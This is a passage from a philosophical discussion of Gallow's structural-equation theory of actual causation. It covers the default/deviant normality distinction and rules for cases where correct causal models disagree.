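Gallow's theory doesn't do away with normality either. Preemption and the case of the hiker who ducks a boulder can have the same equations, so Gallow's models also specify which values are default and which are deviant. Gallow says that any theory using this distinction needs an independent account of it, but doesn't provide one, and works mostly with diagrams of neurons that stay dormant unless stimulated. In *How to trace a causal process* (2023), Gallow still holds that a theory of causation needs something like this distinction. The modeler's choice of variables therefore has less influence on what counts as a cause, but the choice of defaults still has some. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe Gallow's 2021 theory as perhaps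 the current culmination of the counterfactual approach and the strongest competitor to their own, though they argue that theirs fits people's causal judgments better.

One can also give up invariance and adopt a rule for cases where correct models give different results. Gallow mentions two such rules. Under the first, C caused E if C is a cause of E in at least one correct model. Under the second, C caused E only if C is a cause of E in all of them. The first rule makes it hard to show that something was not a cause, since one would have to check every correct model, and the second makes it equally hard to show that something was. The modified definition fits the first rule well, because a single-event cause in one model remains a cause in every conservative extension of that model. The updated definition with Halpern's normality conditions fits the second, because an event that is not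 a cause in one model does not become a cause in any conservative extension.
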